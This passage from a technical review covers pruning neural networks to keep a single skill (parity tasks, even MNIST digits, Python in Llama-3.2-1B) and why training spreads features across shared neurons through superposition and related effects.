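Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, and multiplying that change by the slope of the loss with respect to w estimates the effect on the loss. For example, removing a neuron with two weights, 0.5 and −2, whose slopes are 0.1 and 0.03, would change the loss by an estimated 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.03 × 2 = 0.01. The slopes only need to be calculated once to score every component in the model.

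The estimate assumes the slope stays constant down to zero, and this assumption is less reliable for large changes. In Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the logarithms of the two scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. This is probably because every layer uses the residual stream, so deleting one dimension alters the whole model at once.

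The researchers then delete the components in order of score, lowest first, until the network is as small as they want. This method is greedy, meaning that they never revisit a choice. Finally, for the recovery training, they briefly train the remaining network on the wanted skill.

They can also prepare the network before the cut, by training it on the wanted skill with a group-lasso penalty. The penalty adds up the size of each component, so training now minimises

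L + λR, where R = Σ over components g of √(sum of w² over the weights in g)

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it cheaper to have large weights in a few neurons than small ones in many. Four weights of size 1 add √4 = 2 to the penalty if they all belong to one neuron, but 4 if they belong to four different neurons. Since L covers only the wanted skill, nothing protects neurons that serve only other skills, and the penalty pushes their weights towards zero.

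### Removing one of two unrelated skills

To test the procedure, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a version of the parity task with six control bits and 18 task bits in sets of three. The training data contained two families of tasks. One used the first three control bits, each alone and all three together, and the other used the last three in the same way. The families shared no task bits, and the answers in one were independent of the answers in the other. Even so, some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families.

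The researchers pruned these networks to keep the composite task of the first family. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons, but 1,000 steps of recovery training restored it even in much more heavily pruned networks. This is too little training to learn the composite task from scratch, so a network that recovered must have kept some of its old mechanism. That makes the parity task unusually good for checking whether a skill is gone, because if similarly brief training brings back the unwanted composite task, the network still had traces of it.

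When the researchers pruned as far as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the wanted task, they could often recover part of the unwanted task too. Even among networks with the same design and training data, whether pruning permanently removed the unwanted task depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Success with one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

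Group lasso solved the problem in these networks. After 10,000 steps of training with the penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The penalty may not be the only cause, since training on one task for that long can itself make a network forget another. The extra training also created the separation rather than revealing it. The original networks were as entangled as before, and extracting a different skill requires returning to the original and repeating the training.

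### Even digits

For a more natural task, Michaud and colleagues tried to make a small network that recognises only the even digits in MNIST. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They compared two ways of pruning it, one using group lasso and the other using attribution scores followed by recovery training, with distillation and with training a small network from scratch.

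In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities a large one assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. If the large network gives an untidy 4 a small chance of being a 6, the small network learns something about how the two digits resemble each other. The researchers used a standard adjustment, called a temperature, that raises these small probabilities to make them easier to learn from.

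The experiment compared how many training examples each method needed, at different network sizes, to reach 97% accuracy on new pictures of even digits. Both pruning methods beat distillation and training from scratch, and their advantage was largest when the small network had relatively many neurons. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive pruning reached 97% consistently. Cutting the network to its final size almost immediately and then retraining it often worked best, even though the cut badly damaged its performance. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

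This shows that pruning is a good way to make a small classifier, but the researchers did not test the pruned networks on odd digits. There is little reason to expect that the networks had lost all ability to recognise them. A neuron that responds to the upper loop of an 8 would also help to recognise a 9, and pruning for even digits would tend to keep that neuron.

### Python in a language model

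The experiments with Llama-3.2-1B used next-token prediction on Python files from GitHub as the narrow task. Michaud and colleagues first pruned only neurons, and the loss rose quickly even when they removed relatively few. Training with group lasso made the loss rise much more slowly, although it slightly increased the loss before any pruning. But a small amount of recovery training after ordinary pruning also restored the lost performance and was more efficient overall, so they used that for their main comparison. This was a sensible way to make a small Python model, but it is less reassuring as a way to remove other skills, because in the parity networks ordinary pruning left traces of the other skills and group lasso removed them.

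The main comparison was between pruned models and models of nine sizes trained from scratch or by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models had lost 50% to 95% of their neurons and 50% to 90% of their residual dimensions. For a given size and amount of training data, they predicted Python substantially better than the other models.

The researchers describe this finding as tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model. The pruned models also had an advantage because they started with weights that already encoded a great deal about text and code, while the distilled models started with random weights. Earlier work the researchers cite found that distillation improves substantially if the small model is pretrained first. The result is still useful to anyone who already has a general model, because they can prune it without having to pretrain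 one first.

The most surprising result was that, after recovery training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest attribution scores. In one pair of runs, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions from each of two copies of the model, choosing them by score in one copy and at random in the other. The copy pruned by score was better at first, but by the time it had regained the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats per token, the randomly pruned copy had reached 1.301.

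### Whether there are "Python neurons"

Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features their model needs for Python do not seem to sit in a separate set of neurons, at least not one that attribution pruning identifies. The result shows that the model had no irreplaceable group of neurons for the task, because a moderate amount of training could rebuild whatever was lost when a random half of the model's neurons were removed.

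This is much weaker evidence about where the Python features were before the cut. The copy pruned by score did better before recovery training, so the scores were related to which neurons mattered at that point. Training can then move a function to other components, as Chen and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned similar models. For the residual dimensions, the attribution scores had almost no relation to the actual effect of deleting them, so pruning by score was little different from pruning at random.

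A high score also doesn't show that a neuron is specific to Python, because the scores came only from Python files. A neuron that helps to predict every kind of text could score as highly as one that responds only to Python's indentation. To find neurons specific to Python, the researchers would have to compare these scores with scores on other text. They also did not measure how much English or history each copy retained, so the two copies may have differed in that as well.

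Random pruning does surprisingly well in other settings. *Recovering from Random Pruning* found little difference between random deletion and more careful methods after fine-tuning an image network on its 52 classes. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compared standard methods of choosing which weights to prune from language models, without targeting a narrow skill. In larger models, the differences disappeared with some adaptation after pruning. Similar performance after retraining seems to be common in pruned networks, so it is weak evidence about Python in particular.

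The choice of components may matter more when there is little recovery training. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama models and then retrained them on a few million tokens at most. They got the best results on school mathematics problems when they used such problems, alone or mixed with general text, to choose what to delete. They also scored the surviving components again after pruning. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the old one when they had pruned 10% of the model, but only 0.69 to 0.77 when they had pruned 50%. A ranking made before a large cut is therefore partly out of date even before retraining starts.

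### One module for each class

Researchers have reported more success in dividing classifiers. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) took 16 small networks that recognised digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes, and split each into one module per class. Each module gives a yes-or-no output for its class, such as whether a picture shows a zero.

To make the module for zeros, they run training pictures of zeros through the network and remove connections to and from neurons that stay inactive. The remaining network classifies every picture as a zero, because it has lost the parts that recognise anything else. They then put back some of the connections that are active for other digits, and merge the outputs for those digits into a single "not zero". To classify a new picture, they run all ten modules and choose the positive answer with the highest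 confidence. In the final version, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.01 percentage points, and the modules did at least as well as the original network in 9 of the 16 cases.

However, the modules overlapped a great deal. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two modules share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 for completely separate modules and 1 for identical ones. The averages for the final version were between 0.40 and 0.75. Another version they tried gave much less overlap, with an index of 0.14 or lower in 14 of the 16 networks, but none of those 14 reached an accuracy above 24%, compared with 10% for guessing.

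The modules still had knowledge of the other classes, and they needed it to work, because a detector of zeros has to recognise that a 6 is not a zero. Pan and Rajan wanted parts that developers could reuse and replace, and the remaining knowledge does no harm for that purpose.

*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) extended the method to larger image classifiers. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.77 percentage points, and the modules still closely resembled the original networks, with an average similarity index of 0.63. An overview from Rajan's laboratory, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), describes extending the method to translation models, which can gain a language by adding a module.

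Designers can make a network's parts more distinct by assigning them roles before training. *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022) trained image classifiers in which each class had its own assigned sub-networks. Keeping only the sub-networks for one class gave a working detector for that class with 27% to 38% of the original parameters. That is a useful reduction, but still a large share of the network for one class out of 100. The detector does, however, also have to distinguish its class from the rest.

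Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. Like Csordás and colleagues, they trained masks on a network with frozen weights, but each of their masks selected a module made up of the neurons or channels needed for one class. The combined modules had to agree with the original network on at least 90% of the inputs that the original was least certain about. No two modules could have an overlap above 0.5, and each had to leave out at least 30% of the network.

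A small language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories met both requirements. Its modules disagreed with the original model on 5.2% of the uncertain inputs, and their largest overlap was 0.36. The same kind of model failed on news stories in four categories, with 21% disagreement, and both image classifiers in the study failed. A standard pruning method shows why both requirements are necessary. It produced 14 modules that disagreed with the original on only 1% of the uncertain inputs but were nearly identical to each other, with an overlap of 0.99.

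Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be divided in this way and vision models cannot, but one of their two language tasks failed, so the evidence supports a narrower claim. Even the successful case depended on the modules working together. For one of the 14 categories, the separate module was wrong on half of the uncertain inputs and the other modules compensated for its errors, so it would be a poor specialist by itself.

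### Pruning language models for a task

Recent work on language models has made pruning for a particular task more effective. *From Local to Global* (2025) used medical exam questions to decide what to remove from Llama 2 7B. With 40% of the targeted structure removed, the model did better on such questions than a model pruned by a rival method with only 20% removed. This is good evidence that the choice of examples helps preserve a skill, but it does not show how pruning affected the model's other abilities.

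Most of this work aims only to make the model smaller. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) scores parameters on both general text and text from the task, sorts them into shared and exclusive groups, and combines the scores so that the model keeps its general fluency as well as the skill. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) warns that choosing what to prune with examples from one domain may harm performance in others, so it uses a mix of ordinary language, code and mathematics. These methods are designed to keep abilities that someone making a narrow model would want to remove.

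In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove a skill from a model. They divided each neuron's average activity on text that used the skill by its activity on text they wanted the model to keep handling well. They then deleted the neurons with the highest ratios, 2% at a time, and recalculated after each cut because backup parts of a model sometimes take over from deleted ones. In the largest model in Meta's OPT family, cuts that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, code accuracy fell by about 35%.

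The skills were therefore partly separable, though less so when the tasks were similar. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. Models trained with dropout were mostly easier to divide, which surprised the researchers because they had expected dropout to encourage redundancy. They did not test how quickly the models could relearn the lost skills, because retraining was too expensive. They also could not tell whether pruning had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

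### How a lost skill can come back

The last of those uncertainties affects any test that relies on a pruned model's answers. Salim and colleagues found that pruning damages instruction following first. When they removed 30% of Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Its knowledge and reasoning scores declined much more slowly and were still above half their original level after 50% of the model was removed. They suggest that much of the apparent loss in a pruned model comes from its failure to answer in the expected form, or at all. A pruned coding model might therefore fail a chemistry exam even if it retains most of its knowledge of chemistry.

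A skill can also return after training only on a related task. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined Goedel-Prover-V2, a general model fine-tuned to write formal mathematical proofs. The fine-tuning had reduced its accuracy at using software tools from 89.4% to nearly zero. Training on only 100 examples of tool use in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, substantially improved its use of tools in general. This model had not lost any components, so pruning might have done more lasting damage. But the case shows that a model can score near zero on a skill that a very small amount of related training will restore.

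That is a problem for extraction because the procedure includes recovery training, which could revive unwanted skills along with the wanted one if the two share components. Salim and colleagues found that training on general instructions was slightly better than training on mathematics problems for recovering from pruning, even when the test was mathematics. The data that best repairs a specialist may therefore also be the most likely to restore its other abilities.

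### Many circuits or one algorithm

How small a specialist can be depends on whether a model's general ability comes from many task-specific circuits or from one shared algorithm, a question Michaud and colleagues leave open. There is some evidence for both. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that mattered most for mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing. They switched off random groups of heads, recorded the effect on each skill, and used a statistical method to identify the heads responsible. Switching off as few as five heads reduced performance on a skill by up to 60% while largely sparing unrelated tasks. Larger models tended to show more of this specialisation.

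However, the model performed poorly when the researchers kept only the heads for one skill and silenced most of the others. They also found "universal heads", whose removal damaged many skills at once. The specialised parts seem to depend on a common core, which explains why it can be easy to break a skill by removing a few heads but hard to extract it by keeping equally few.

The parity experiments suggest how such a core could form. The composite task in those experiments was almost impossible to learn without the simpler ones, and its circuit probably included theirs. If real skills build on each other in the same way, a specialised model needs the parts for its own skill and for everything that skill depends on. Writing Python may depend on a good deal of English, arithmetic and general reasoning, while recognising even digits depends on little more than recognising strokes.

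The two views differ on how much smaller a network can be when its task is narrower. If a model is mostly a collection of separate circuits, the smallest network that matches it on Python should be much smaller than the smallest that matches it on all programming languages, and one that only has to sort lists in Python should be smaller still. If the model uses a single shared algorithm, the minimum size should hardly change. Michaud and colleagues tested one language-model task and one subset of the digits, so their results cannot show whether the minimum size keeps shrinking as the task narrows.

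## Why training spreads features over many neurons

Pruning has trouble separating skills because most features are spread over many neurons and most neurons serve several features. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for larger networks. A shortage of neurons should ease as networks grow, for example, but overlap that arises by chance from the random starting weights may persist. In one case, the sharing is useful, and separating the tasks completely would make the network worse.

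### No reward for lining up with neurons

In the small network described earlier, rotating the hidden units by 45 degrees changed none of the outputs, so training did not favor the layout with one task per neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) distinguishes the parts of a network that have a privileged basis from those that don't. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so nothing makes its individual dimensions special. Rotating everything the layers write to the stream, and reversing the rotation wherever they read from it, leaves the function the model computes unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along a single dimension. A layer of ReLU neurons does have a privileged basis, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

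A privileged basis somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are each either 0 or 1, and two neurons receive the mixtures (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. When only the second feature is present, the second neuron's input is −0.71, which the ReLU changes to 0. Undoing the mixing then gives 0.5 for both features instead of 0 and 1. If each neuron receives just one of the features, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged.

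Elhage and colleagues observed this incentive in networks with 40 ReLU neurons trained to compute the absolute values of up to 100 features. When each feature was present in at least 30% of the examples, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and when each feature was present in only one example in 1,000, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The incentive also disappears if a network can avoid using the ReLU. When the task was only to reproduce the input, networks with adjustable biases learned positive ones, which kept the sums above zero, so the neurons behaved as if they had no ReLU.

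Individual neurons in language models may be more informative than is often thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computations took as few units when the units were neurons as when they came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for better units than neurons. A circuit that uses few neurons is easier to study, but it may still share those neurons with other circuits.

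More data would not remove the freedom either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for the older kind of disentanglement, in which each part of a representation stands for one factor of variation. Suppose two or more independent factors, such as an object's size and colour, generate a set of pictures. There are infinitely many ways to recombine these factors into new variables with exactly the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones. A model trained only on the pictures has no way to identify which set of variables produced them.

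The proof again uses a rotation. We convert each factor to its percentile, and then to the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. Independent variables that follow this curve have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate them by, say, 45 degrees and then reverse the two conversions. Each resulting variable mixes size and colour, but a picture generator that undoes the mixing will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities.

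The theorem rules out learning disentangled factors from unlabelled data alone. Labels or assumptions built into the learning method can make it possible, but the assumptions in the methods available in 2019 were not good enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. The random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

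The theorem concerns factors rather than tasks, so it doesn't rule out a modular language model. But modularity has the same difficulty, because a designer who wants separate parts needs something in the architecture, the training objective or the labels that favours them.

### More features than dimensions

A network may also have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues studied it with a very small network:

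h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n features, and h is a shorter list of m numbers from which the network must rebuild the input. Each feature i has a direction in the smaller space, given by column Wᵢ of the weight matrix. The list b contains biases. In the experiments, a feature was zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was

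L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over inputs and features, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

How much feature j contributes to the output for feature i depends on Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, the presence of one feature changes the output for the other, which is called interference. In a network without the ReLU, interference always increases the loss by more than representing an extra feature reduces it, so the best solution is to represent the m most important features and ignore the rest. The ReLU makes extra features worthwhile because it replaces negative interference with zero. A negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

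The case of two features and one hidden dimension shows why sparsity matters. The network can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can represent them in opposite directions with W = [1, −1]. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exactly right unless both features are present at once. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S and both are equally important, the average losses are

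ignoring one feature: p/3 − p²/4

using opposite directions: p²/3

Ignoring a feature causes error every time it appears, although the bias can reduce the error a little by supplying the feature's average value. With superposition, error arises only when both features appear together. If each is present 10% of the time, the loss is 0.031 when one feature is ignored and 0.003 with superposition. At 1%, the loss with superposition is about 100 times lower. Ignoring a feature gives the lower loss only when the features are present more than four sevenths of the time.

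Importance matters because a minor feature can interfere with a major one. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, ignoring the second adds I(p/3 − p²/4) to the loss, while representing the two in opposite directions adds (1 + I)p²/6. When each feature is present 10% of the time, including the second lowers the loss if it is a tenth as important as the first, but not if it is a hundredth as important.

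### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

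A pentagon shows what superposition does to pruning. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, and the first lies exactly along neuron 1. Each feature's weight on neuron 1 is the cosine of its angle, and its weight on neuron 2 is the sine. With both neurons in place, a feature contributes to its own output with strength cos² + sin² = 1. Deleting a neuron removes one of these two terms:

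| Feature | Angle | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Strength left without neuron 2 | Strength left without neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 10% | 90% |

Without neuron 2, feature 1 is intact, but the other four are damaged and some become indistinguishable. Features 3 and 4 have the same weight on neuron 1, so when either appears, the outputs for both rise by the same amount. The same is true of features 2 and 5. Deleting neuron 1 instead removes feature 1 completely and also damages the other four.

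If one task used feature 1 and another used the other features, deleting neuron 2 would preserve the first task but leave strong traces of the second. Deleting neuron 1 would remove the first task but also harm the second. Unlike in the earlier example with two hidden units, a rotation doesn't help, because a two-dimensional space can have at most two directions at right angles to each other.

In this toy network, the engineer could instead delete the column of weights for feature 1 without harming the other four features. This is possible because the features are the network's inputs, so each has its own column. In the middle of a deep network, the network computes features from other features that are also in superposition, and there may be no weights that belong to just one feature.

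In superposition, the arrangement of features also depends on whether they appear together. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never appeared at the same time, the networks tended to represent them in opposite directions. Features that appeared together tended to be at right angles. In one experiment, a network with ten hidden dimensions was trained on two groups of ten features, where the features in a group always appeared together. The network represented each group with ten directions nearly at right angles to one another, so both groups used the whole space.

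This is discouraging for anyone who wants to separate unrelated tasks. Python and cooking rarely appear in the same passage, so their features can share neurons with little loss in performance. The tasks that a person would most expect to find in separate places may therefore be the easiest for training to overlap. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, whose features are unknown and vary much more in frequency and importance.

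### Superposition in language models

A language model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in only a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that the resulting interference between their representations helps explain scaling laws, the regular way a model's loss falls as it gets larger.

They used a version of the same toy model in which some features were more common than others. To control the amount of superposition, they added a term to training that either shrank the feature directions or pushed them towards length 1. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, their theory predicts that the loss falls only as 1/m^0.2, where m is the network's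 width, so doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13%. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and most of the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions averages about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between token directions in the final layer, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

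This is only indirect evidence that superposition causes the improvement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the final layer but do not show why the loss falls throughout the network. Liu and colleagues expect the other layers to add to the loss, and the wider models they compared were generally deeper too. A better test would be to change the amount of interference in a language model and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

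If their account is right, reducing superposition would make a model of a given width worse. In the toy experiments, among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, whereas someone who wants separable features would try to reduce it.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a one-layer transformer trained at Anthropic, with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. A table of how strongly each token favours every possible next token would need 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. But the model's direct connection between tokens passes through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. That connection consists of two matrices containing about 2.1 million numbers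 in total, so training cannot set every entry in the table independently.

The entries that result from multiplying these matrices are called virtual weights. Some are interference weights, which connect two understandable parts of the model but are useless or harmful. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" (as in ACETYLCHOLINE) favours "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect of this weight makes the predictions worse. Other parts of the model almost cancel it out. If training could have set this weight separately, nothing would have pushed it to become large.

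Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model in this way, including the connections to and from features extracted from its neurons, and obtained about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect on the output raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. However, in a random sample, almost half of the virtual weights helped the model on average, so removing only the useless and harmful ones would still leave a very dense network. The researchers estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that a different choice of features would reveal a simpler structure.

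These results also show that a strong connection is poor evidence that two parts work together on a task. Filan and colleagues' clustering test treats larger weights as stronger links, so it could give misleading results for the same reason, although it used the ordinary weights between neurons.

### Accidents of the starting weights

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are more than enough of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with networks similar to the toy model above. In its main example, only one feature was present at a time, and training included a penalty on the total activation of the hidden neurons. This penalty is lower when one neuron represents a feature than when several do.

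The random starting weights give each feature slightly more weight on some neurons than on others. Training increases this advantage until a single neuron carries the feature, but nothing in the process ensures that different features end up on different neurons. If n features land at random on m neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons are not needed. Interference can separate a pair if both features have weights of the same sign, because each then activates the output for the other. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU sets the interference to zero, so training does not push the features apart.

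Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. Unlike superposition, it brings the network no benefit, and another set of starting weights would produce different pairs. This might help explain why the random seed mattered so much when Michaud and colleagues pruned their parity networks, although they did not test this.

A similar process can concentrate features in attention heads. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) proved a theorem about a simplified model with three heads and two tasks. The features U, V and W are each +1 or −1. In task A, the input contains U and V, and the right answer is bV. In task B, the input contains U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW. The model should therefore ignore U in task A and use it in task B, but it cannot distinguish the two tasks.

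The model's answer multiplies each feature by a coefficient, which is the sum of contributions from the three heads. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the coefficients for U, V and W, the average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

The best compromise is to set w₀ to a/2, w₁ to b and w₂ to c. The loss doesn't depend on how the heads divide these values between them. One head could supply all of a/2, or each could supply a third of it.

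Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent concentrates each feature in one head. A head's contribution to a feature is o · v · tanh(q · k), where o, v, q and k are trainable numbers. When all four are small, the error has a very small slope with respect to each one, because that slope depends on the product of the other three. A head with a slight advantage therefore learns faster, and it removes most of the error before the other heads have learned much. If the typical size α of the starting weights is small enough, the contributions from the other heads never exceed a constant times α⁴.

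The theorem has strict conditions. The model receives the features as separate inputs and doesn't have to learn them. Its weight matrices are diagonal, so a head cannot mix one feature with another. Training starts from very small random weights and takes small steps of a fixed size, using the exact average loss over noiseless data. Real language models do not meet these conditions, but the theorem shows that gradient descent can concentrate a feature even when doing so doesn't lower the loss.

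However, even when each feature is concentrated in one head, several features can share that head. Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, so all three features have separate heads only two ninths of the time. U has a head to itself with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. When it does, deleting that head reduces the error on task A from a²/4 to almost zero but raises the error on task B from a²/4 to about a².

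The researchers also looked for heads whose removal improves real language models. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and two language tests. In all 12 combinations, removing one to three heads improved accuracy on examples not used to choose the heads. SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, but nine of the 12 gains were under three percentage points. Conflicts between tasks could explain these gains, but Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their theorem establishes the cause.

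### Sharing that makes a network better

In superposition and incidental polysemanticity, unrelated features share neurons. Different tasks can also use the same features because they need the same information, such as the meanings of common words.

*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) presents this kind of sharing as a goal. It proposes a single network, ONE, that learns new skills without losing old ones. When a new task arrives, a copy of ONE learns it, perhaps by slow trial and error, and may forget some earlier skills. The original network then trains on recordings of the copy performing the new skill and of previous versions performing the old ones. Repeating this process adds more skills to the same network, and pruning can compress it further.

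Schmidhuber argues that compression forces the network to find what partly similar skills have in common. The network would then represent the common part once, as a subnetwork that several skills use, which would make new related skills faster to learn.

Sharing a routine between skills can reduce the number of weights needed. Suppose each of k skills needs a common routine with R weights, plus P weights of its own. Separate networks need k(R + P) weights in total, while one network that shares the routine needs R + kP. With ten skills, R = 900 and P = 100, the totals are 10,000 and 1,900. The shared routine can also learn from the examples for all ten skills, instead of just one.

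Schmidhuber's paper proposes a design and argues for it, but does not show that ordinary training produces shared routines. The results discussed earlier are mixed. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice instead of reusing it, which fits the idea that networks need pressure to compress before they reuse their parts. Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, however, probably learned the composite task by reusing their solutions to the simpler ones.

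Useful sharing also limits how completely anyone can remove a skill. In the example above, deleting everything that belongs only to an unwanted skill would remove 100 of the 1,000 weights the skill uses. The other 900 have to stay because the remaining skills need them. Restoring the skill would then require retraining only the 100 deleted weights. A dangerous ability that consists mostly of ordinary abilities would be hard to remove for the same reason, even from a network with no superposition.

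### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that networks trained by gradient descent tend to have fractured and entangled representations, even when their outputs are perfect. In a fractured representation, the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces instead of representing it once. In an entangled representation, parts that ought to be independent affect each other.

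The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it for every pixel produces the whole image. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected pictures they liked and a program generated new variations by mutating and combining the networks behind them. Many rounds of selection produced recognisable images such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

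Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved networks into ordinary layered ones, then trained other networks with the same architecture by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the internal representations were very different. In the evolved skull network, many neurons showed clean, symmetrical patterns, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while keeping the skull coherent. The neurons in the trained network had irregular patterns, and changing its weights tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of a face.

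They suggest that how a network reaches the final picture matters, because the evolved networks could develop symmetry early and add details later, whereas gradient descent fitted the pixels of the finished skull directly. The duplicated addition and the separate weights for "jump" that Csordás and colleagues found give some independent support to the idea of fracture.

The Picbreeder comparison is limited, though, because the two sets of networks differed in what they were selected for as well as in how they learned. A network trained to draw one fixed picture gains nothing from representing which changes would produce another plausible skull. It might develop a more orderly representation if it had to draw thousands of different skulls. Visitors to Picbreeder, by contrast, kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting, which may have favoured networks in which small changes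 had meaningful effects.

The evidence from larger models is also more mixed than the hypothesis suggests. In the language models that Han and colleagues studied, related tasks shared more of their most important neurons than unrelated tasks did. This is some evidence of orderly reuse, though it doesn't rule out fractures within each kind of reasoning. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to large models, but their experiments show that tidy and messy networks can both produce a perfect output, so we can't tell from performance alone which kind training has produced.

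### What more width would change

Adding neurons should eventually remove superposition, but adding a moderate number may mainly let the network represent more features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width of the toy model with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Although all the features were equally common and equally important, narrow networks represented only some of them and gave the others directions of almost zero length. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width the network represented all of them.

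Guo and colleagues found that the critical width grows roughly as

E · log(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. For their example, this is 50 × log(200), or about 265, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves open. A network can therefore represent 10,000 features with far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. When some features are more common than others, the rarest are the last to be represented, and the critical width is larger.

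Beyond that point, extra width reduces the interference between features. The smallest possible average squared overlap between n directions of equal length in m dimensions is

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

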